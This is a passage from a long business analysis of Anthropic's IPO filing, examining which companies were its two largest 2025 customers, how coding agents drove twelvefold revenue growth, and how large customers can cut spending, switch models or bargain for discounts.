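Anysphere was therefore independent throughout 2025, and it still was when Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June 2026. If Cursor was one of the two customers, the 2025 figure counts spending by Anysphere and its subsidiaries, but not anything SpaceX itself may have spent on Claude. It would be fair to call that customer "Cursor, which SpaceX now owns". Calling it "SpaceX" suggests that SpaceX, whose AI division makes the rival Grok models, was itself buying half a billion dollars' worth of Claude.

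Under the new ownership, Cursor and the rest of SpaceX are a single customer from 14 August 2026.

SpaceX and Microsoft could have been named because a hurried reader mistook Anthropic's suppliers for its customers, but their ownership of Cursor and Copilot explains the pairing much better. Both companies sell computing to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, lists them with Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, as the four partners to which Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion. The mistake would be easier to make because "SpaceX", "Anthropic" and "largest customer" appear together in reports about SpaceX's revenue. But it would more naturally have produced Amazon and Google, whose contracts with Anthropic are far larger than Microsoft's.

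The source of "a fifth" is harder to trace. Two shares of 12% make 24%, which nobody would normally round to 20%. If the writer meant "more than a fifth", the statement is vague but true. The five largest customers together supplied 21% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic published those results on 2 November, too late for an October article. "A fifth" is less accurate than "nearly a quarter", and it is not evidence that the companies named beside it are the two customers.

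### Other candidates

The investors who talked to The Information were guessing from what they knew of the market, and they may have overlooked a buyer that didn't publicize its purchases. Any other candidate would need to have spent about $550 million on Claude in 2025.

Amazon is the most serious alternative. Alexa+, the version of its voice assistant introduced in 2025, runs partly on Claude, and Amazon has many other products and a large staff of programmers. The draft prospectus described the cloud companies as both customers and resellers. But no report gives a figure for Amazon's own use, and Amazon develops models that can do some of the same work more cheaply.

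Anthropic's filing might help show whether Amazon, a major investor, is one of the two customers. SEC rules require a company to describe large transactions with anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. However, according to the cover of the public filing, Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. If Amazon's stake is non-voting, the rule may not cover its purchases of Claude.

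Google is a weaker candidate. It is also an investor, a reseller and, according to the draft, a customer. But its Gemini models compete with Claude in almost every use, including programming, so it had little reason to build its own products on a rival's model. Its engineers may use Claude heavily, but a bill of half a billion dollars would be surprising.

Some companies listed as Anthropic customers are too small to be one of the two. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, had revenue of $593 million in 2024, according to Sacra. It would have had to spend nearly all of that on Claude, but most of its sales come from a business older than AI coding assistants. Lovable, which creates apps from written instructions, was raising $150 million in July 2025, about a quarter of what it would have had to spend.

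Large companies that buy Claude for their own staff also spend too little to be one of the two customers. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. At $20 per person a month, the 2026 price of a standard business seat, that many subscriptions would cost $113 million a year. Heavy use could add to this, but the bill would have to be nearly five times as large, and Deloitte would have had to start in January. The data company Snowflake has a partnership with Anthropic worth $200 million over several years.

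People keep suspecting large technology companies and makers of coding tools because these sums are so large. A company spends $550 million on Claude either by running it for millions of its own users or by employing a very large number of programmers who use it.

| Candidate | Known use of Claude in 2025 | Evidence on the sum | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | Models in its code editor | Possible if it spent about 70% to 90% of its revenue on Claude | Anysphere's 2025 accounts |
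| Microsoft | GitHub Copilot, Office, its own engineers | None, though it could easily pay | A statement or leak of its total payments to Anthropic |
| Amazon | Alexa+ and other products | None | A disclosure of its purchases as an investor in Anthropic |
| Google | Reported as a customer, uses not specified | None | The same kind of disclosure |
| SpaceX | None reported | None; bought Anysphere only in August 2026 | The date of the purchase already rules it out as Cursor's owner in 2025 |

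### How strong the identification is

Reuters read the draft and reported that two customers each accounted for about 12% of 2025 revenue. That is nearly certain, and so is the fact that SpaceX did not own Cursor that year. No public document has so far identified either customer.

Cursor was probably one of the two customers. The Information reported, without attributing the claim to anyone else, that Cursor was among Anthropic's largest customers. Cursor could also have spent that much, since most of its revenue was going to AI models. The best reason to doubt this is that Cursor changed its default model in August 2025.

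Microsoft is the most likely candidate for the other customer, though the case for it is weaker than the case for Cursor. It had ample money and a popular product that used Claude all year, and the investors' guess may reflect real knowledge of the market. But nobody has published a figure for Microsoft's 2025 spending that would test the guess, and the customer could be Amazon instead. The pair "Cursor and GitHub Copilot" is less certain than either name alone, because both have to be right. If Cursor has a three in four chance of being right and Microsoft two in three, the pair has about an even chance, or slightly better because the two guesses come from the same people and are likely to be right or wrong together.

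Amazon and Google are guesswork at present. An article that states any of these names as a disclosed fact has gone beyond its evidence.

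## How business use of Claude drove the twelvefold growth

Anthropic's revenue rose by about $4.2 billion in 2025. Whichever companies the two customers were, most of that growth came from other buyers, chiefly businesses that paid for more text as they gave Claude longer tasks.

### From a $1 billion pace to a $9 billion pace

Anthropic (2025) put its run-rate revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by August, when it announced a $13 billion funding round in September. Press reports put the figure at $3 billion in May, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) lists $7 billion by October in *Anthropic acquires Bun*. In an April 2026 announcement about computing capacity, Anthropic (2026) gave a figure of about $9 billion for the end of 2025, so the "$10 billion" that Quartz used was a little high even as a run-rate.

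A company chooses the period behind its own run-rate and no auditor has to check it, so these figures are worth checking against the accounts. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports first-quarter revenue of $376 million. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives $787 million for the second quarter. Sacra quotes $2.545 billion for the first nine months, which agrees with the third- and fourth-quarter totals given earlier.

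| Quarter of 2025 | Revenue, $ million | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue × 4, $ billion | Run-rate at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | 376 | | 1.5 | About $1 billion at the start |
| April to June | 787 | 109% | 3.1 | $3 billion in May |
| July to September | 1,382 | 76% | 5.5 | Over $5 billion in August |
| October to December | 2,040 | 48% | 8.2 | $7 billion by October, about $9 billion at the end |

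The two sets of figures agree well, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have flattered its run-rate in 2025. A $9 billion run-rate means about $750 million of revenue in December. Monthly totals of $610 million, $680 million and $750 million would add up to exactly $2.04 billion for the quarter, and October's $610 million would make a run-rate of $7.3 billion, close to Willison's figure. (The monthly split is an illustration.)

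Anthropic's revenue for the year was only half its December run-rate because the company reached that rate at the very end of the year. If the run-rate had risen in a straight line from $1 billion to $9 billion, revenue for the year would have been the average of the two, $5 billion. Actual revenue was somewhat lower because the run-rate rose by fewer dollars in the early months than in the later ones.

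Revenue grew twelvefold while the run-rate grew only ninefold because the twelvefold figure compares all of 2025 with all of 2024, and Anthropic sold very little in early 2024. By January 2025, its annualized sales were already 2.6 times its 2024 total. If sales had stayed at that rate all year, revenue would still have grown by about 160%.

Percentage growth in revenue slowed in each quarter of 2025, although the dollar increase got larger each time. Percentage growth sped up again in the first quarter of 2026, when revenue was $4.73 billion, more than in all of 2025.

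### How a coding agent runs up a bill

Customers who paid by usage supplied 83% of revenue in 2025. Their bills depend on tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. Sacra lists the late-2026 price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the cheaper models, as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

A coding agent calls the model many times to complete one task, whereas a chatbot usually calls it once per question. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the program sends the model that request and some standing instructions. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file, and the program opens the file and sends back its contents. The model's next reply may be to open another file or change the code. After a change, the program runs the project's tests and sends back any error messages. This repeats until the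 tests pass or the agent stops without fixing the bug.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the whole exchange so far. If the first call contains c tokens and each round adds another g, then n calls use this much input:

input = n × c + g × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose the first call contains 20,000 tokens, each round adds 2,000, and the model writes 500 tokens per call. Anthropic discounts input it has already processed, so the last column assumes that reused text costs a tenth of the normal price.

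| Job | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Full price | With discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat question | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | $0.007 | $0.007 |
| Short agent task | 40 | 2,360,000 | 20,000 | $4.92 | $0.85 |
| Longer agent task | 80 | 7,920,000 | 40,000 | $16.24 | $2.30 |

Even with the discount, the short agent task costs about 120 times as much as the chat question. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the discounted bill by 2.7, because later calls include more history. A company with 100 programmers can therefore multiply its spending without hiring anyone, by giving agents longer tasks or running several at once.

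Spending data from 2026 show a large gap between coders and other users, though a smaller one than in this example. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark quotes the prospectus on businesses with an enterprise plan in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, these businesses spent an average of less than $75 a month on Claude for each employee who didn't use Claude Code. They spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month, on each of the top 5% of employees who did use it. The gap between a typical coder and a typical non-coder must be smaller, because this comparison includes only the heaviest coders.

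People also began to delegate more. Anthropic studied seven months of Claude Code sessions and found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while users more often had the agent deploy and run code, analyse data or write documents. The researchers estimated from freelance job postings that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. Anthropic was studying its own product, but changes like these would raise spending per user.

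Usage billing has no built-in limit on what a customer can spend. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relays a consultant's story that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That is nearly as much as each of the two large customers spent in all of 2025. It would also have been about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the story needs better evidence than a consultant's account of an anonymous client.

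A programmer who pays a fixed price for Claude Code can give it longer tasks without paying more, up to the plan's limit, and Anthropic bears the computing cost. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* describes how both companies later moved business customers from heavily discounted plans to API prices. Some of the growth in agent use in 2025 therefore brought in less revenue than the same use would have in 2026.

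If the maker of a coding tool charges users a flat fee but pays Anthropic by the token, longer tasks raise its bill but not its income. This is one way a fairly young company could become one of Anthropic's largest customers.

Computing costs grew more slowly than revenue during the year. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a ratio of revenue to computing cost of 0.69 for the fourth quarter, or about $1.45 of computing per dollar of revenue. Those costs include training new models, so they don't show whether Anthropic made or lost money on a typical coding task.

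### Claude Code and the models of 2025

Anthropic released seven models in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. It promoted most of them heavily for programming. The releases were too close together for quarterly revenue figures to show the effect of any one of them.

Claude Code first appeared in February 2025 as a research preview, an early version for testing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The full release followed in May.

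By the start of September, Claude Code had a run-rate of over $500 million, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Anthropic said the run-rate reached $1 billion in November and named Netflix, Spotify, KPMG, L'Oréal and Salesforce among the companies using Claude Code. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the run-rate was over $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year, so it was probably between $1 billion and $1.25 billion at the end of 2025.

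That was only 11% to 14% of Anthropic's run-rate at the time. If revenue from Claude Code rose steadily between the announced figures, the product earned about $360 million in 2025, or 8% of the company's revenue. (This is a rough estimate, partly because Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides the price of a subscription between Claude Code and the rest of the plan.)

Many accounts credit Claude Code with more of the growth than this. Willison had suspected that it made up a large part of Anthropic's run-rate. Parekh attributes the whole rise in revenue since early 2025 to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Cowork came out in January 2026, so it contributed nothing to 2025 revenue, and Claude Code's direct contribution was modest.

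Anthropic's revenue run-rate had already tripled to $3 billion by May, when Claude Code was just becoming generally available. So most of the revenue in those months must have come from customers who called Claude from their own software or from other companies' coding tools.

Claude Code may also have contributed to the growth indirectly. According to GeekPark's summary of Anthropic's account, software developers and other professionals start using Claude themselves and then persuade their employers to adopt it. A programmer who liked Claude Code might have led a company to build on the API, and that spending wouldn't appear in Claude Code's total.

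### What the customer counts add

In September 2025, Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers. The number of large accounts, which it defined as customers with over $100,000 each in run-rate revenue, had grown nearly sevenfold in a year.

The prospectus uses a stricter definition that requires $100,000 of revenue over the previous twelve months. GeekPark reports about 20 such customers at the end of 2023, and Tully gives 950 for 30 September 2025. There were 11,900 a year later. The two definitions can give very different counts for a fast-growing company. A business that began spending $20,000 a month in August 2025 had a run-rate of $240,000 but had paid only $40,000 by the end of September, so it counted as a large account only under the run-rate definition.

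By February 2026, over 500 customers were also spending at an annual rate of more than $1 million, up from a dozen two years earlier.

These counts are good evidence that many organisations had begun to pay large sums for Claude, but poor evidence of how evenly the revenue was distributed. Five hundred customers paying just over $1 million each would bring in about $500 million a year, less than one of the two largest customers did in 2025. The $3.5 billion that didn't come from those two averages less than $12,000 for each of the 300,000 businesses, and even that average is too high because the total includes individual subscriptions.

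Individuals could not have driven the growth, because subscriptions brought in only 17% of revenue, even counting the plans that businesses bought for their staff. Anthropic also has a small consumer audience for a company of its size. Only 5.4% of US internet users were likely to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*.

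### Surveys and outside measures

The best-known estimate of Anthropic's market share comes from Menlo Ventures, one of its investors. Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, and 54% for coding. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) repeats the coding figure as a sign of Anthropic's strength.

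Menlo took part in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round and gains if other investors think Anthropic is ahead. Menlo also chose whom to survey and how to convert their answers into dollars, though its stake doesn't make the survey wrong. Indirect spending is also hard to measure in any such survey. A business whose programmers use Cursor pays its maker, Anysphere, and the business's managers may not know how much of that money goes to Anthropic.

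The 40% figure is at least plausible. OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, but that total includes ChatGPT subscriptions sold to tens of millions of consumers, which a survey of business spending leaves out.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, can see which suppliers its clients pay. In Ramp's data, Axios reports, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, so OpenAI had more throughout 2025. If Menlo is right that Anthropic was already ahead in spending by November, its customers must have spent more on average than OpenAI's, as one would expect of companies that run coding agents. But Ramp's clients don't represent all businesses, and a company that buys Claude through Amazon may show up only as an Amazon customer.

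In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic cited an outside analysis estimating that Claude Code wrote 4% of all public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) on GitHub, up from about 2% a month earlier. Most companies keep their code private, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much paying customers used Claude Code.

Anthropic's accounts show how much revenue it had, and they are more reliable than the surveys and usage data. Those other sources are useful only for showing what customers were buying Claude for, and both indicate that coding was a large part of it.

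### The two customers' part of the increase

The two customers brought in about $1.1 billion in 2025. Their 2024 spending isn't public, but it can't have been more than Anthropic's total revenue that year, $386 million, so they accounted for between about $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion of the growth.

If the two customers spent nothing in 2024, their $1.1 billion accounts for 26% of the $4.2 billion increase. In that case, everyone else's spending rose from $386 million to $3.485 billion, or about ninefold. If the two did spend something in 2024, they account for less of the increase, and other revenue grew faster.

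| The two customers' spending in 2024 | Their part of the 2025 increase | Growth in all other revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 26% | 9.0-fold |
| $50 million | 25% | 10.4-fold |
| $93 million | 24% | 11.9-fold |
| $200 million | 21% | 18.7-fold |

If the two customers spent $93 million in 2024, their spending grew as fast as everyone else's and their share of revenue stayed the same. In the extreme case where they were Anthropic's only customers that year, they would account for 17% of the increase in revenue. Because the reported 12% shares are rounded, the upper limit on the two customers' part of the increase could be about 27% rather than 26%.

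So Anthropic would have grown about ninefold even if neither customer had ever paid it anything, assuming everyone else had behaved the same way, which they might not have. If one of the two was Cursor, some of its users would probably have used Claude Code or another tool built on Claude instead, and Anthropic would have kept part of the money. But some companies may have started buying Claude because their programmers first tried it in Cursor.

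Usage-based revenue was $3.796 billion in 2025. Subtracting $1.1 billion for the two customers and the estimated $360 million for Claude Code leaves at least $2.3 billion, about half of Anthropic's revenue, from all the other companies and developers that paid to use Claude. This amount would be larger if some of the Claude Code money came from subscriptions. Anthropic has published the least about this part of its revenue.

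The 950 large accounts make it unlikely that a handful of companies supplied nearly all the other revenue. Its ninefold growth doesn't show that it was widely spread, though, because several more customers could have been just below the 10% threshold.

Even a company with many customers can depend on one kind of work. PitchBook considers customers' heavy use of Claude in software development a strength, because it makes switching harder, but also a concentration risk, because Anthropic's revenue base would narrow if business spending on AI coding levelled off or spread across specialised tools. Netflix and L'Oréal are in different industries, but both use Claude Code. If a rival's model became clearly better or cheaper at writing code, Anthropic could lose business from many customers at once, including ones too small to appear in any disclosure about customer concentration.

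## How a large customer can cut its spending or bargain for less

A company that pays for Claude by usage can cut its bill by sending Claude less work, without cancelling anything. It can also move the work to another supplier's model or its own, and a credible threat to do so may be enough to win a discount.

### What customers have promised to pay

Kahn, citing the public S-1, writes that much of Anthropic's revenue is not backed by long-term commitments and that its contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with limited or no notice. This matches the draft's warning about many of the largest clients.

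Some customers have made firm commitments, which the accounts report as remaining performance obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that the figure combines deferred revenue, such as the unused eleven months of a subscription that a customer paid for in December, with the part of non-cancellable deals that Anthropic hasn't yet counted as revenue. Sacra puts the total at $13.8 billion on 30 September 2026, up from $10.8 billion on 30 June.

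Customers' commitments at the end of September 2026 were three times Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025, but they equaled only about 75 days of revenue at the third quarter's pace. At the end of June, they equaled about 85 days at the second quarter's pace. Commitments grew by 28% over the summer while revenue grew by 47%, so a smaller share of the business was under contract by the end of September.

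Even those 75 days of revenue aren't guaranteed to be recognised in the next 75 days, because some of the contracts run for several years and Anthropic can recognise much of the revenue only as customers use the service. The total also doesn't show how much the largest customers owe.

A minimum commitment can be far below what a customer actually spends. Suppose a customer spends $600 million a year and has promised to spend $600 million over three years. It could cut its spending to $200 million a year, and Anthropic would lose two-thirds of the revenue with no claim against anyone. (There is a possible error in the other direction. Accounting rules let companies leave contracts of a year or less out of the figure, so firm commitments may be somewhat larger than $13.8 billion.)

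Anthropic has been trying to get more of its revenue under contract. Kahn reports that it increasingly steers business customers towards non-cancellable multi-year deals that offer cheaper tokens in exchange for a fixed minimum spend. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long-term contracts, and notes that some organisations have already pulled back because of usage costs.

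A buyer that follows this advice may pay more to keep its freedom. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic as taking a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, which has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. A company can usually hold that line only when it has other buyers for its capacity. Anthropic probably did, since Rijo reports that its third-quarter costs included $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at well above the price of its multi-year contracts.

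### Moving requests to another model

In Cursor or GitHub Copilot, a programmer picks a model from a menu or lets the product choose, and the product sends the request to whichever company runs that model. Anysphere or GitHub can move work away from Claude by changing the default or the rule that assigns requests, and users don't have to install anything. They can also send simple requests to a cheap model and hard ones to Claude. These changes let them pay Anthropic less while keeping their contract in force and Claude on the menu.

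Other businesses have more to do, because they have built Claude into a process that runs without anyone choosing a model. Before replacing it, they would normally run a set of past tasks through both models and compare the results. Several things can go wrong:

- The company has usually adjusted its instructions to suit Claude's habits, and another model may read the same words differently.
- An agent has to call tools in an exact format. A model that gets 1% of its calls wrong will make at least one mistake in about a third of 40-call tasks, though it may recover from some of them.
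- Other software may depend on the layout of the answers.
- The new supplier may have different rules on storing data or refuse different requests.

A customer also needs to test the cost per task, because a model with cheaper tokens can cost more to use. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice as much as Sonnet 5.5. In the earlier coding-agent example, a 40-call task at Opus prices costs about $1.70 after the discount on reused text. If a model at half the price needs 80 calls for the same task, it costs $2.30.

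The work involved in switching varies even within one company. Beam AI, which sells software for running agents, advises customers to identify which of their processes have easy substitutes for Claude and which depend on its specific behaviour. Beam AI benefits when companies worry about relying on one supplier, but the advice is sensible. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says one of the hurdles Anthropic still faces is becoming almost impossible to replace.

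Coding tools that offer several companies' models have to test each new one anyway, which makes switching easier. If the investors are right in guessing that Cursor and GitHub Copilot were Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025, those two were among the customers that could switch most easily.

Companies that sell coding tools may have had the strongest motive to cut their spending. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. A bank or retailer among them would gain little by retesting everything with a cheaper model to save a fifth of that cost. For a coding company that spends most of its revenue on models, the same percentage saving could determine whether it makes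 a profit.

### How often businesses switch

Most of the evidence on switching is indirect. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) uses Ramp's spending data to compare how much companies buying AI tools for the first time spent on Anthropic and on OpenAI. OpenAI led 60 to 40 in early December 2025. The two were level about ten weeks before the article appeared in March, and by publication Anthropic had over 73%.

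First-time buyers' choices swung by 33 points in little more than three months, which shows how quickly opinion about the models can change. Existing customers probably move more slowly because they have to retest their systems when they switch. But according to Sacra, companies commonly use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new releases change which model is better at a given task.

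Anthropic may have lost business to such a shift in the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes its slower third quarter partly to a "rough patch" in model quality relative to rivals, citing the poor reception of three versions of Claude Opus, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. This is one commentator's reading, and others attributed the slowdown to the season. Revenue still rose by 47% that quarter, so added spending far exceeded any losses from customers who left or cut back.

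Anthropic's net revenue retention supports the same conclusion. This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. Rijo gives it as approximately 900% at 30 September 2026, meaning that customers from the year before were paying about nine times as much in total. However, the figure can stay high even if a single large buyer leaves. If a customer that supplied 10% of the group's earlier spending had left completely, the other customers' spending would have needed to grow tenfold instead of ninefold to produce the same 900%.

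According to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026), both companies want to phase out their own employees' use of Claude to rely less on other companies' AI. Microsoft's plans matter more than most customers' because it may have been one of the two large customers of 2025.

A large customer can also spend less while remaining an Anthropic customer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report from August that customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. Some of those alternatives are Claude models. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times as much as Sonnet 5.5, so moving a task from Fable to Sonnet cuts the cost of that task by 80% if it uses the same number of tokens.

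Large buyers have reasons other than price to keep a second supplier ready. Van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, searched the S-1 for risks that had already occurred. He found a service outage in March 2026 and a shutdown in June, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after the US government restricted their export. A business that had built its product on either model needed a substitute immediately.

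### Replacing Claude with a model of one's own

A buyer can start from an open-weight model instead of moving its spending to one of Anthropic's direct rivals. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numerical settings it learned in training, so anyone with enough computers can run it and train it further.

According to Sacra, Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Starting from an existing model spares Cursor the most expensive stage, training a general model from scratch. Cursor can then train the model on the jobs its users ask for, such as finding the right file or making a change across several files, and offer it alongside Claude. When a user picks Composer, Cursor pays for the computers that run it and pays Anthropic nothing.

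Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, so Composer 2.5 had no effect on the 2025 figures.

Building a model makes more sense the more a company spends. The yearly saving, before the cost of developing the model, is:

saving = spending on Claude × share of work moved × (1 − cost of own model relative to Claude)

In the table, a company moves half of its work to its own model, which costs 30% as much to run as Claude. Both figures are illustrative.

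| Yearly spending on Claude | Yearly saving | Revenue Anthropic loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| $10 million | $3.5 million | $5 million |
| $550 million | $193 million | $275 million |

The first company's saving would pay for at most a researcher or two. The third, which spends as much as each of Anthropic's two large customers did in 2025, could fund a sizeable team and a lot of computing. Revenue from a few very large buyers is therefore more exposed to this kind of substitution than the same revenue from thousands of small ones.

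Some buyers won't send their code to a Chinese company, but they can still use Chinese models through an American provider. Sacra notes that Fireworks runs Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and offers not to retain customers' data.

The quality of the models is a better reason to doubt that customers will replace much of their Claude usage with their own models. A model trained for a narrow set of jobs can do those well and still fall short on long or unusual tasks, which use the most tokens. Users who can choose between the two models will notice the difference. Cursor kept offering Claude after building Composer, and probably would not have done so if Composer had satisfied everyone. A company also has to repeat part of the training whenever a better base model appears.

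### When the supplier is also a competitor

Claude Code does much the same work as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, so Anthropic competes with companies that buy from it. It has a cost advantage over them. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers' tokens at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If a programmer on a $20 monthly plan uses $20 worth of Claude at API prices, a coding tool that pays those prices has nothing left. At the average cost, Anthropic would spend about $3 to serve the same programmer through Claude Code. (The 15 cents leaves out the cost of training the models, which Anthropic also has to recover.)

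A tool maker in that position has good reason to develop its own model or favour another supplier. It also has to consider that Anthropic might cut off its access.

In June 2025, Anthropic reduced the access to Claude of Windsurf, a code editor similar to Cursor. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that the company had lost nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere, and users who wanted Claude could connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Anthropic restored access after Cognition bought Windsurf in July.

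OpenAI later took a similar step against Cursor. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026) reports that on 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, OpenAI proposed to withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November. The State of AI explains that OpenAI used a clause that let it end the agreement after a change of ownership, and that it gave 76 days' notice, the longest the agreement allowed. OpenAI said it did this because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms.

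Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude inside Cursor, the opposite of how the company had treated Windsurf. With fewer rival models available in Cursor, Claude should get more requests, at least for a time. But Cursor's new owner develops the Grok models and would presumably prefer that users choose them.

Customers outside coding face the same problem. Spellbook sells software that drafts and reviews contracts inside Microsoft Word. Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude* presents it as a successful customer. Then in February 2026 Anthropic released a tool for companies' in-house lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) pointed out that law departments might now buy directly from Anthropic instead of from companies that sell products built on Claude.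 According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic's Claude for Legal entered its market.

Spellbook is a medium-sized company, and Sacra doesn't say how much spending it moved. The case is useful mainly as an example of a satisfied customer shifting its spending after Anthropic became its competitor. It also suggests that a business can move quickly if its product already supports several models, as Spellbook's does.

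Anthropic's entry may not have hurt Spellbook much, however. Spellbook's chief executive, Scott Stevenson, says in Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos* that weekly product demonstrations rose from about 200 to 450 after news of Claude's legal tools. The rise suggests that Anthropic had drawn more lawyers into the market, though not every demonstration leads to a sale. If competition enlarges the market like this, some of Anthropic's customers may have less reason to leave than Spellbook evidently thought it had.

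Users' preferences limit how far a company can cut back on Claude. Spellbook writes that lawyers find Claude's drafts need less editing than ChatGPT's. Spellbook's *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI* (Pajkovic, 2026) says that Claude now edits documents inside Word and costs much less per user than specialised legal software, though Claude lacks data on standard market terms. These are marketing pages, but Spellbook gains little by praising a competitor unless its readers are already asking about Claude.

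A company that removed Claude from its product would have to explain why to users who want Claude, and some of them would buy it from Anthropic instead. Users have less influence over which model handles requests they never see, such as a check that runs in the background and that any competent model could perform.

### Price cuts and discounts

Anthropic can also keep all of a customer's work and still earn less from it. When Anthropic compared the third quarter of 2026 with the second, it estimated that new model prices and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Without that reduction, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

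Sacra attributes the whole $600 million to price reductions. Anthropic's estimate combines changes in list prices, which apply to every customer, with discounts that individual buyers negotiated, so it can't be used to work out how much the largest buyers saved by bargaining.

A price cut can leave revenue unchanged or higher if customers respond by using more. When the price falls by a fraction d, usage has to rise by d/(1 − d) to keep revenue level. A 20% cut requires 25% more usage, and a 50% cut requires usage to double. EconoTimes reports that higher usage made up part of the $600 million. Such an increase is more likely with agents than with most products, because a company may automate tasks at a lower price that were too expensive before.

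Anthropic has room to cut its price on a single large contract. At an average serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, it would still earn something on a customer that had negotiated half off. The most a customer would pay is the price of an alternative, plus something extra to avoid the trouble of switching. A coding-tool company with a working substitute can therefore push for a much lower price than a bank that would have to retest dozens of processes.

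A customer can use a cheaper model as leverage without switching to it. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". On this view, Anthropic could keep nearly all of Claude's customers and still have to charge them less. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the household-appliance company Mill, went further in an email to Axios, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" for AI companies. Rogers considers some open models as good as the expensive ones. If that were true of the work most businesses do, it would be hard to explain why customers were paying Anthropic nine times as much as a year earlier, but a customer can ask for a discount even if it is true of only part of that customer's work.

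### Customers who break Anthropic's rules

Some revenue is at risk because Anthropic itself may turn customers away. Anthropic estimates that customers who were violating its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Van Ess found in the S-1 that Anthropic counts the money it receives before it restricts or ends such a customer's access.

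EconoTimes rightly warns against reading the range as a forecast of lost sales. A customer may correct a violation and stay. Anthropic also gave no timetable for stricter enforcement and can't have identified every violation.

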